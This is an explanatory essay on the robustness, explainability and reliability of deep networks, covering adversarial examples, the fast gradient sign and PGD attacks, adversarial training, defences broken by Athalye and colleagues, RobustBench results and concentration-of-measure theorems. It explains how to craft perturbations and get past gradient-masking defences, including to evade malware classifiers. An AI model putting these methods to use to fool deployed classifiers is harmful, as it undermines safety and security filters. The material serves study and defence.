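# Why Deep Learning Is Not Yet Trustworthy, and What Mathematics Can Guarantee About Its Robustness, Explainability and Reliability

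## What a deep network computes and what it would take to trust it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions or billions, which engineers set by fitting the function to examples instead of writing down rules. These networks recognise speech, label photographs and generate chatbot text, and companies use them to sort job applications and score credit. They can be extremely accurate on typical data. But a change to the input too small for a person to notice can completely change the output, and the wrong answer can receive a higher confidence score than the right one did. People cannot read the reason for either result from the parameters. Mathematicians have responded by looking for guarantees, which are statements about a network that come with a proof.

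In *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, a column in the Harvard Data Science Review, the Munich mathematician Gitta Kutyniok (2025) counts the lack of reliability among the major obstacles to AI worldwide. She argues that only a deep mathematical understanding of how networks train and decide can remove it, because that understanding would yield error bounds like those engineers have in other fields. Her argument fits some of the problems in the column better than others. A break-in to a hospital's computers is largely a matter of ordinary security, and an error bound will not reduce the amount of personal data used in training. The case is much stronger for instability and unexplained decisions, because those faults lie in the function the network computes, which mathematics can study.

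### The formula

Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, a review of the mathematics of deep learning, define a feed-forward network as a nest of simple maps. With three layers it reads

f(x) = A₃ σ(A₂ σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the input written as a list of numbers, each A is a matrix of weights, each b is a list of numbers called biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Deeper networks repeat the middle step. If σ(t) = max(0, t), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, then f is a ReLU network. Without σ, f would be a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), however many layers it had. A classifier outputs one number per class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score.

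*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and all biases set to zero. The first layer computes 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the input (0, 1), these are 1, −2 and 1, and the ReLU changes the −2 to 0. Calling the results a, b and c, the second layer computes 2a − 7b + c, 3a + 6b − 5c and −a + 4b + 9c. These are 3, −2 and 8, which the ReLU changes to 3, 0 and 8. The survey's example has no classification layer, but we can add one that scores class 1 as the sum of the first two numbers and class 2 as the third. Class 2 then wins by 8 to 3, a margin of 5.

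Raising x₁ from 0 to 0.2 changes the scores to 5.8 and 5.4, so class 1 now has the higher score. Extrapolating linearly from the slopes at the starting point would give 4.4 and 5.4, with class 2 still ahead. The extra 1.4 for class 1 comes from the middle unit of the second layer, which the ReLU had held at zero but which turned positive as x₁ increased. A ReLU network is affine as long as no unit switches on or off, and its slopes change wherever one does. Much of the difficulty in proving anything about such networks comes from these changes.

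### Training, testing and the sources of error

Nobody picks the weights of a real network by hand. Practitioners collect examples, pairs of an input xₙ and a right answer yₙ, and split them into a training set and a test set. They choose an architecture (how many layers, how many units in each) and a loss function ℓ that measures how far an output is from the right answer. Then they adjust the weights, usually by some variant of gradient descent, to make the average loss over the N training examples small:

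L_N(f) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

Engineers want a network to have a low expected loss L(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss over all the data the network could be given. They can't compute it because they don't know the distribution the data come from, so they estimate it on a test set. If a network classifies 99% of 10,000 held-out images correctly, the standard error of that figure is about 0.1 percentage points, so the true accuracy very probably lies between 98.8% and 99.2%. This is already a respectable guarantee, and it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But the test images must be independent draws from the same distribution as the images in later use, and the engineers must not have tuned the network on them.

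How far a trained network f falls short of perfection depends on several things at once, which Hartmann and Richter separate. Let g be the best network that the chosen architecture allows, and h the best function of any kind, both judged by expected loss. Then

L(f) − L(h) = (L(f) − L_N(f)) + (L_N(f) − L_N(g)) + (L_N(g) − L(g)) + (L(g) − L(h))

The last difference is the approximation error. Controlling it requires knowing which architectures can represent the target function well, especially when the input has many dimensions. The difference L_N(f) − L_N(g) is the optimisation error. Reducing it means minimising a function with many valleys, on which, as Kutyniok notes, gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point or even any minimum. The two remaining differences compare loss on the training data with loss on all data, and together they make up the generalisation error.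 Controlling this error requires understanding how a finite sample can ensure anything about inputs outside it.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose the best possible function errs on 1% of new inputs, because some images are illegible. Suppose also that g, the network of this architecture that does best on new data, errs on 2% of new inputs and 1.8% of the training set, while the trained network errs on 4% of new inputs and 0.5% of the training set. The trained network's excess error over the best possible function is then 3 percentage points, which split into 3.5 − 1.3 − 0.2 + 1. The optimisation error, −1.3, is negative because training looked for the best fit to the training set and found a network that fits it better than g does.

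In practice, only the two figures for f can be measured. The rest of the equation has to be handled by theory, which requires assumptions about the data. Hartmann and Richter cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no learning algorithm works well for every data distribution. Any bound on the error of a learned classifier therefore depends on restricting in advance what the data may look like.

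### Measuring a small change

Hartmann and Richter observe that robustness and interpretability do not appear in this equation. Defining robustness requires a measure of how much an input has changed.

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. An image can be written as a list of 784 coordinates, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A perturbation δ is a list of 784 numbers added to the image. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the size of the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding every perturbation of norm at most ε, the perturbation radius, gives a ball of images around the original, which in the ℓ∞ norm is a cube.

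The two norms permit quite different perturbations. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 allows every pixel to shift by a tenth of the grey scale at once, a change that can have a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to flip from black to white, or all of them to shift by 1/28, roughly 0.036. A claim that a network withstands perturbations of size 0.1 is therefore meaningless without a specified norm. Neither norm matches human eyesight particularly well. A digit moved sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a reader, but the change is large in both norms.

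A few lines of algebra give the exact distance from the input (0, 1) to the nearest point where the small network above changes its answer. Near this input, class 2 leads class 1 by the smaller of 5x₂ − 20x₁ and 7x₂ − 37x₁. In the ℓ∞ norm, the worst change of size ε raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by ε each. The lead disappears when 7(1 − ε) = 37ε, which gives ε = 7/44, or about 0.159. In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is about 0.186. The answer provably does not change within these radii, and a radius with such a proof is called a certificate.

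### Average case and worst case

High average accuracy implies almost nothing about such radii. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is always "yes". Suppose also that the interval is divided into 100 cells of length 0.01, and a network answers "no" on the first hundredth of each cell, a strip 0.0001 wide, and "yes" everywhere else. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this because it can produce any zigzag line with finitely many corners, including one that dips below zero on exactly those strips.

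This network's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered inputs) is 99%, but every input lies within 0.01 of an error. Its robust accuracy at that radius, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every perturbation of up to 0.01, is therefore zero. With 10,000 cells and correspondingly thinner strips, the clean accuracy is still 99%, but every input lies within 0.0001 of an error. A bigger test set would not reveal this weakness, because the clean accuracy it measures really is 99%.

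The example is contrived, and experiments are needed to show whether trained networks resemble it. In one worrying case, Hartmann and Richter added a barely visible perturbation to a portrait of Thomas Bayes. The image classifier Inception-v3 labelled the original "cloak" with a score of 67.30% and the altered copy "mosque" with 97.48%. The altered copy is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to produce a wrong answer.

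To take such alterations into account, one replaces the loss at each input by the largest loss within the ball around it, which turns the expected loss into

E[max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y)], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This measure takes the worst perturbation of each input but still averages over the inputs, so failures on rare cases may barely affect it, just as they may barely affect ordinary accuracy. If one patient in 200 has an unusual anatomy, a diagnostic network can misdiagnose all of these patients and still score 99% overall.

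### Robustness, explainability, reliability

People use "robustness", "explainability" and "reliability" loosely. Kutyniok, for example, treats a lack of reliability as nearly the same as a lack of trustworthiness. Narrower meanings are more useful. A network is *robust* if its answers stay correct when its inputs change in a stated way, whether by a perturbation of bounded norm or by a shift in the data between training and use. The definition has to include correctness because a network that answers "7" to every image never changes its answer but is useless. A network is *explainable* if someone can state which aspects of an input led to a given output, in a form that others can check against the network. Such an explanation may be accurate even when the output is wrong. A network is *reliable* if there is a bound, known before use, on how often it errs or on how far its stated confidence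 differs from its actual accuracy.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. Huang and colleagues, who took their idea of trust from the car and aircraft industries, asked for both certification before a product goes into service and an explanation of its behaviour whenever somebody needs one afterwards. Kutyniok adds that the explanation method must be reliable, since an unreliable explanation gives no good reason to trust a doubtful output.

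*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires high-risk systems, such as software for sorting CVs, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. *Article 86*, in the Service Desk's text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision based on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system significantly affects them. This right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the Act generally covers systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that.

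The word "appropriate" sets no numerical threshold, and the technical standards that should define it are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Kutyniok worries that until terms like "right to explanation" have a mathematical definition, they will mean whatever suits the economic interests involved.

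### What to ask of a guarantee

The word "guarantee" conveys little by itself, because theorems about neural networks differ so much. They make different assumptions about the data, the architecture or the attacker. They may hold on average or for the worst input in some set. The quantity they bound may be an error rate, a radius, or the probability that a set of answers contains the right one. The bound also may or may not be computable for the network in use.

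The test score of 99% assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution. It holds on average and bounds an error rate, and anyone with labelled data can compute it for any network, even one whose weights are secret. The radius of 0.159 assumes nothing about the distribution and covers even the worst perturbation in the ball. But it applies to only one input, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, and computing it requires the weights. Universal approximation, the theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, gives no guarantee about a particular trained network. It establishes that a good network exists but leaves open whether training will find it.

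Guarantees also vary in strength. Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Boolean guarantees either confirm a property or return a counterexample, approximate ones bound the true answer from one side or both, and statistical ones come with a stated tolerance for error. The size of the network often determines which kind is feasible. The small network has six ReLU units and hence at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns of units switched on and off, few enough to check by hand. Each further unit can double that number, so nobody can list the patterns for a network with a million units. Analyzing such a network requires either an exact method that avoids listing them or an approximate one.

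## How small or natural changes of input break a trained network

The zigzag network with 99% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy was contrived, but ordinary training produces networks that are about as bad. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers under attack, a conventionally trained network labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or eight brightness levels on an ordinary screen, the network's accuracy drops to 0.0%.

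Security researchers met this problem early because malware authors want filters to misclassify their files. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers that look for malware in PDF files and found them easy to evade. Such a classifier computes a score that is positive for malicious files. Their attack changes a malicious file step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while keeping it within a set distance of the original. An attacker who cannot inspect the classifier can train a substitute on similar files and attack that instead.

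Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", although the pictures showed various objects. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) produced an error on every training image, while larger Gaussian noise, of size 0.1, produced none. Perturbations designed for one network also fooled others, though less often. Those designed for a slightly larger network fooled the digit classifier 20.3% of the time.

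### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that chosen changes are so much more powerful than random ones because networks behave almost linearly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of size 0.02, some positive and some negative. Changing one input by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.00063, which is negligible. But an attacker can lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one by the same amount. All 3,072 changes then lower the score, by a total of about 1.93. If the direction of each change is random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.00063, or about 0.035.

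If the score is the logarithm of the odds and the classifier starts out 80% confident, the attack cuts its confidence to 37%, while the random change typically moves its confidence by about half a percentage point. In general, changing each of n inputs by ε, with weights of size m, can move the score by εmn, but typically moves it by only εm√n if the signs of the changes are random. The attack can therefore move the score √n times as far as a typical random change, which is 55 times here and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. This is why an attacker can easily find errors that random changes rarely cause.

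A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a ReLU network is affine wherever no unit switches on or off, so its slopes can play the part of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which replaces the input x by

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives how fast the loss rises as each input increases. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, as computing the gradient for the weights does in training. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A change of this size is visible but leaves the digits readable.

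The method can be worked through by hand on the small network with two inputs. At (0, 1), class 2 leads by 5, and its lead shrinks when x₁ rises or x₂ falls. With ε = 0.16, just above the certified radius of 0.159, the method moves to (0.16, 0.84), where class 1 wins by 4.68 to 4.64. A linear estimate from the slopes at the starting point would still have class 2 ahead by 1. This estimate understates how much the lead shrinks, but the signs of the slopes still give a step that changes the predicted class.

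In a large network, the best direction can change as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, computes a new gradient at each, and returns the image to the allowed ball whenever it leaves. Attackers often restart PGD from several random points because it can get stuck, just as training can.

### Training on attacked images

The obvious remedy is to train the network on the attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as the min-max problem of finding the weights θ with the lowest worst-case loss, as defined earlier:

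min over θ of E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the inner maximum by attacking the current network, and the trainer then works on the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Adding random noise to the training images is a poor substitute. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on their digit network, the error under attack stayed at 86.2% or higher, while training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%.

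If training could make the true inner maximum small for an image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on it, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the approximation was good, because they attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, points out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.4 on some image but misses a perturbation that would give 6, training uses only the 0.4. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and the trained network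 has to be tested against further attacks.

Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and later tests by RobustBench measured 44.04% for their method. Both figures are a large improvement on zero. The method requires much more computation, however, because ten attack steps per image mean roughly ten extra passes through the network for every update of the weights. Faster versions take a single step, but they can suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly learns to resist the one-step attack while losing its resistance to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step configuration that avoids this failure in only about half of training runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided it, and their average robust accuracy was 50.45%.

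### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until somebody attacked them properly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors had claimed they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the nine relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient.

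Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the network behind it is as fragile as before. Athalye and colleagues got around this kind of defence by applying the rounding as usual when computing the output, but replacing it with a smooth approximation, such as "output equals input", when computing the gradient. Other defences transformed the image at random, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group of defences ran a long calculation on each image, which made gradients vanish or explode, and a change of variables helped with these.

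These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, not counting the adversarial training that some of them also used. It fell to 55% for the seventh, on the easier task of recognising digits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

Existing attacks can reveal some signs that a robustness test is unreliable. A one-step attack should not beat a multi-step one, and an attacker who cannot see the gradients should not do better than one who can. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is at fault and the measured robustness is weak evidence that the network is robust.

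Researchers who test their own defenses have an incentive to choose a weak attack, perhaps without noticing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one looks for the nearest point where the network's answer changes, and the fourth uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks can reveal more failures than any one of them alone. For example, if two attacks each break 40 images in 100 but have only 30 of those in common, together they break 50. According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the testing literature, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks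 and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

### The leaderboard and the price in accuracy

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) made AutoAttack the standard test for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks so that developers could not simply tune their defences to AutoAttack. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

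The invitation also changed the top of the list. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation that suppresses small variations in the internal features of networks that had already gone through adversarial training. This raised the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Much of the apparent gain came from a weakness in the test, because an attack that replaces the operation with a smooth approximation lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy likewise appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78% but fell to 42.25% under such an attack.

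The unmodified network from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) thus ranks first on CIFAR-10. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. An archived copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 has no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024, so the top-ranked network may not be the best anyone has built.

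Leaderboards of this kind do not show how accurate a network could have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared the clean accuracy of each of the 186 defended networks on four RobustBench lists with that of several ordinary networks, including the best on record and one of the same or a closely related architecture. The table gives averages in per cent, with losses in percentage points.

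| Images and perturbation radius | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary network | Loss against similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

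ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary networks often have stronger architectures. But about half of the comparisons in that column use a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary network's accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the losses are 7.92, 4.04, 13.96 and 8.52 points.

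Averages over many years of research also make current defended networks look worse than they are. Bunzel takes the modified network of Amini and colleagues as the best on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the record of 99.5%, but only about a point below the conventionally trained network on RobustBench. The second comparison favours the defended network, which is far larger and was also trained on the synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly, about 21 points below the record.

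Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, cite the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues for the view that more computing power alone is unlikely to bring networks to human-level robustness. They trained a different architecture, whose units behave like coupled oscillators that pull one another into step, without adversarial examples. It reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation radius of 8/255.

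That is higher than anything on the RobustBench list, but it comes from a different test. The oscillators start in random states, so the attack has to average over random draws, and it used 20 per gradient. Randomness and long repeated calculations were among the things that hid gradients in 2018. Habibi and colleagues knew this and also ran attacks that need no gradient from the network. Still, Talluri describes how an earlier family of randomised defences, which clean up images with a generative model, collapsed once researchers computed its gradients correctly and sampled enough draws. The new result needs the same tests from outside researchers before anyone relies on it.

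### Patterns that predict but break

Linearity explains how many small changes can together have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that are so sensitive to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the weights respond to patterns that do predict the right answer, but that people do not notice and a small perturbation can reverse.

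In one experiment, researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels are wrong, so a picture that plainly shows a dog may be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

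The visible contents of the pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned this from the perturbations, which contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible contents would be consistently wrong on real images. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The result also helps explain why an attack designed for one network works on others, since separately trained networks can pick up the same fragile patterns.

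Not every adversarial example is of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about real ones. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues therefore shows that fragile, predictive patterns exist and that ordinary training uses them, but not how much of the problem they account for. It also makes the loss of clean accuracy less surprising, because a network that has to ignore such patterns has less evidence to use.

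### Changes that nobody designs

All these figures concern perturbations inside a ball of fixed size, and resistance to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 defended networks, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, on which robustness fell below random guessing if the attacker could pick the worst combination. Language models are also still vulnerable to adversarial inputs, including text that automated searches produce.

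Fog, blur and cheap cameras can cause errors without any attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones. Many of these corruptions change pixels by far more than 8/255, so a network that resists every change up to that size may still fail on them.

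Networks can lose accuracy even on clean, ordinary photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, which is too much to be chance, since the standard error with 10,000 images is at most half a point. The new photographs came from a slightly different distribution, and the guarantee that a test score provides holds only for the distribution the test images came from.

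Some of these failures come from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data and the usual test data for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in some hospitals' images than in others', so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. A shortcut of this kind can fail when the network is simply used at another hospital, whereas the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues keep predicting the answer in new photographs until someone perturbs them.

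Broader training data can make a network much more robust to natural changes of input. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions. CLIP and ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet network, both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same kinds of object CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

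Later vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are much more capable, but they too can fall back on what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy, often giving the usual number instead of the one in the picture. Unaltered images would not have exposed this error, because the usual number would have been correct. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may count better.

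## Theorems on why trained networks are sensitive

Each failure described so far came from a particular network trained in a particular way, so better methods might have avoided it. Several theorems show that, under stated assumptions, every classifier, every training method or every network of a certain size must be fragile, which limits how much better methods can help. How much these theorems explain about real networks depends on whether real images satisfy the assumptions and on how large the numbers in the theorems are.

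### Errors that lie close to almost every input

Suppose each input consists of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 photograph, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The length of such an input is nearly always close to √3,072, or about 55. Suppose also that a classifier errs on exactly those inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. These inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and have a total probability of 1%. Half of all inputs have a first coordinate above 0, so they lie within 2.33 of an error. Since 99% of inputs have a first coordinate above −2.33, they lie within 4.66 of an error, which is about 8% of a typical input's length.

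Placing the errors in a different region of the same probability would not make the classifier more robust, because the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that no such region has fewer points near it than a half-space. Higher accuracy moves the errors away only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only about doubles the distance to the half-space, which then begins at 4.75.

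Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, credit Gilmer and colleagues with first applying it to classifiers, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. An earlier paper by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody gave the general theorem. Take all regions with a probability of at least α, enlarge each by a distance ε, and let h(α, ε) be the smallest probability that results. Then any classifier with error rate α satisfies

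share of inputs with an error within ε ≥ h(α, ε)

The proof is short because the misclassified inputs form a region of probability α, and an attacker can move any input within distance ε of that region into it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, compared with an even spread over all possible images, and suppose the classifier assigns this class to at most half of all possible images. The share of the class that the classifier either gets wrong or can be made to relabel by a change of ℓ2 length ε is then at least

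1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class consists of pure random noise, U is 1, and a change of length 1 suffices for 99.97% of its images.

This theorem covers any rule for labelling images, including a person's. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes the two lines of proof by their definitions of an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point with a label other than the original class, so even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the true classes come close together. The general theorem counts a nearby point only if the classifier labels it wrongly, so a classifier that never errs has none. If photographs were spread out like random noise, people's labels would also change under tiny perturbations. They don't, which is a good reason to doubt that photographs are distributed this way.

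When U is large, the formula guarantees nothing about small changes. Suppose night pictures have pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and day pictures between 0.5 and 1. With 3,072 pixel values, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds 18. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 0.5 still labels nearly every picture correctly after any change of length up to 13.

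High dimension by itself is therefore harmless. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a block of four identical ones. The enlarged digits have 3,136 pixels and twice the ℓ2 length of the originals. The perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also exactly doubles, so it is unchanged relative to the length of the image. Ordinary training nevertheless produced much more fragile networks on the enlarged digits, so the training must be the cause. Adversarially trained networks were far harder to attack on the enlarged digits than on CIFAR-10, which has about the same dimension but more varied pictures.

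Mahloujifar and colleagues tested how strongly real images concentrate by searching for regions that hold a given share of the images but have few others nearby. In the ℓ∞ case, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the region. On CIFAR-10 they found a region that holds 5.94% of the test images and only 18.13% when enlarged by 8/255. Concentration therefore can't force a classifier with a 6% error rate to fail on more than about 18% of images under attack. Another region grew from 14.22% to 29.21% of the images, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a clean error of 12.70%, failed on 52.96% under attack. The gap was much smaller on MNIST with a radius of 0.3, where the enlarged region held 8.28% of the images and the network failed on 10.70% under attack.

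Newer networks have closed much of the CIFAR-10 gap. The top network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of clean images and at least 26.29% under attack, so concentration might account for at most 18 of those 26 points. These are estimates from a finite sample, and it may be that no network could learn to make its errors in such a favorable region. Still, the estimates leave room for better classifiers.

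The Gaussian calculation is better suited to copies of a single photograph with Gaussian noise added, since the noise satisfies the assumption by design. If a network errs on 1% of the noisy copies, and the errors form a half-space, the nearest error lies 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the photograph. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares such predictions with attacks on image networks. In one case the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.081 and the attack found an error at 0.159, and in another the predicted distance is 0.246 and the attack found one at 0.189. Both predictions are accurate to within a factor of two. The calculation also connects attacks with ordinary mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training helped mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

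### Accuracy from evidence that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proposed a different reason, which concerns the evidence in the data. Mahloujifar and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that, for some learning problems, no classifier can be both robust and accurate. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, one strong feature agrees with the label, +1 or −1, most of the time, say 95%. Many other features are almost pure noise. Suppose there are 3,072 of these, each with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.042 in the direction of the label. One such feature is nearly useless on its own, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99% of the time.

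An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.084 can reverse all of these weak tendencies. An input whose strong feature is right then looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To be 99% accurate on unaltered data, a classifier must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one, and after the attack this gives the wrong answer. If the strong feature is right with probability ρ and the classifier's error on unaltered data is β, its accuracy under attack is at most βρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95 and β = 0.01, this limit is 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so it is more robust but four points less accurate on unaltered data.

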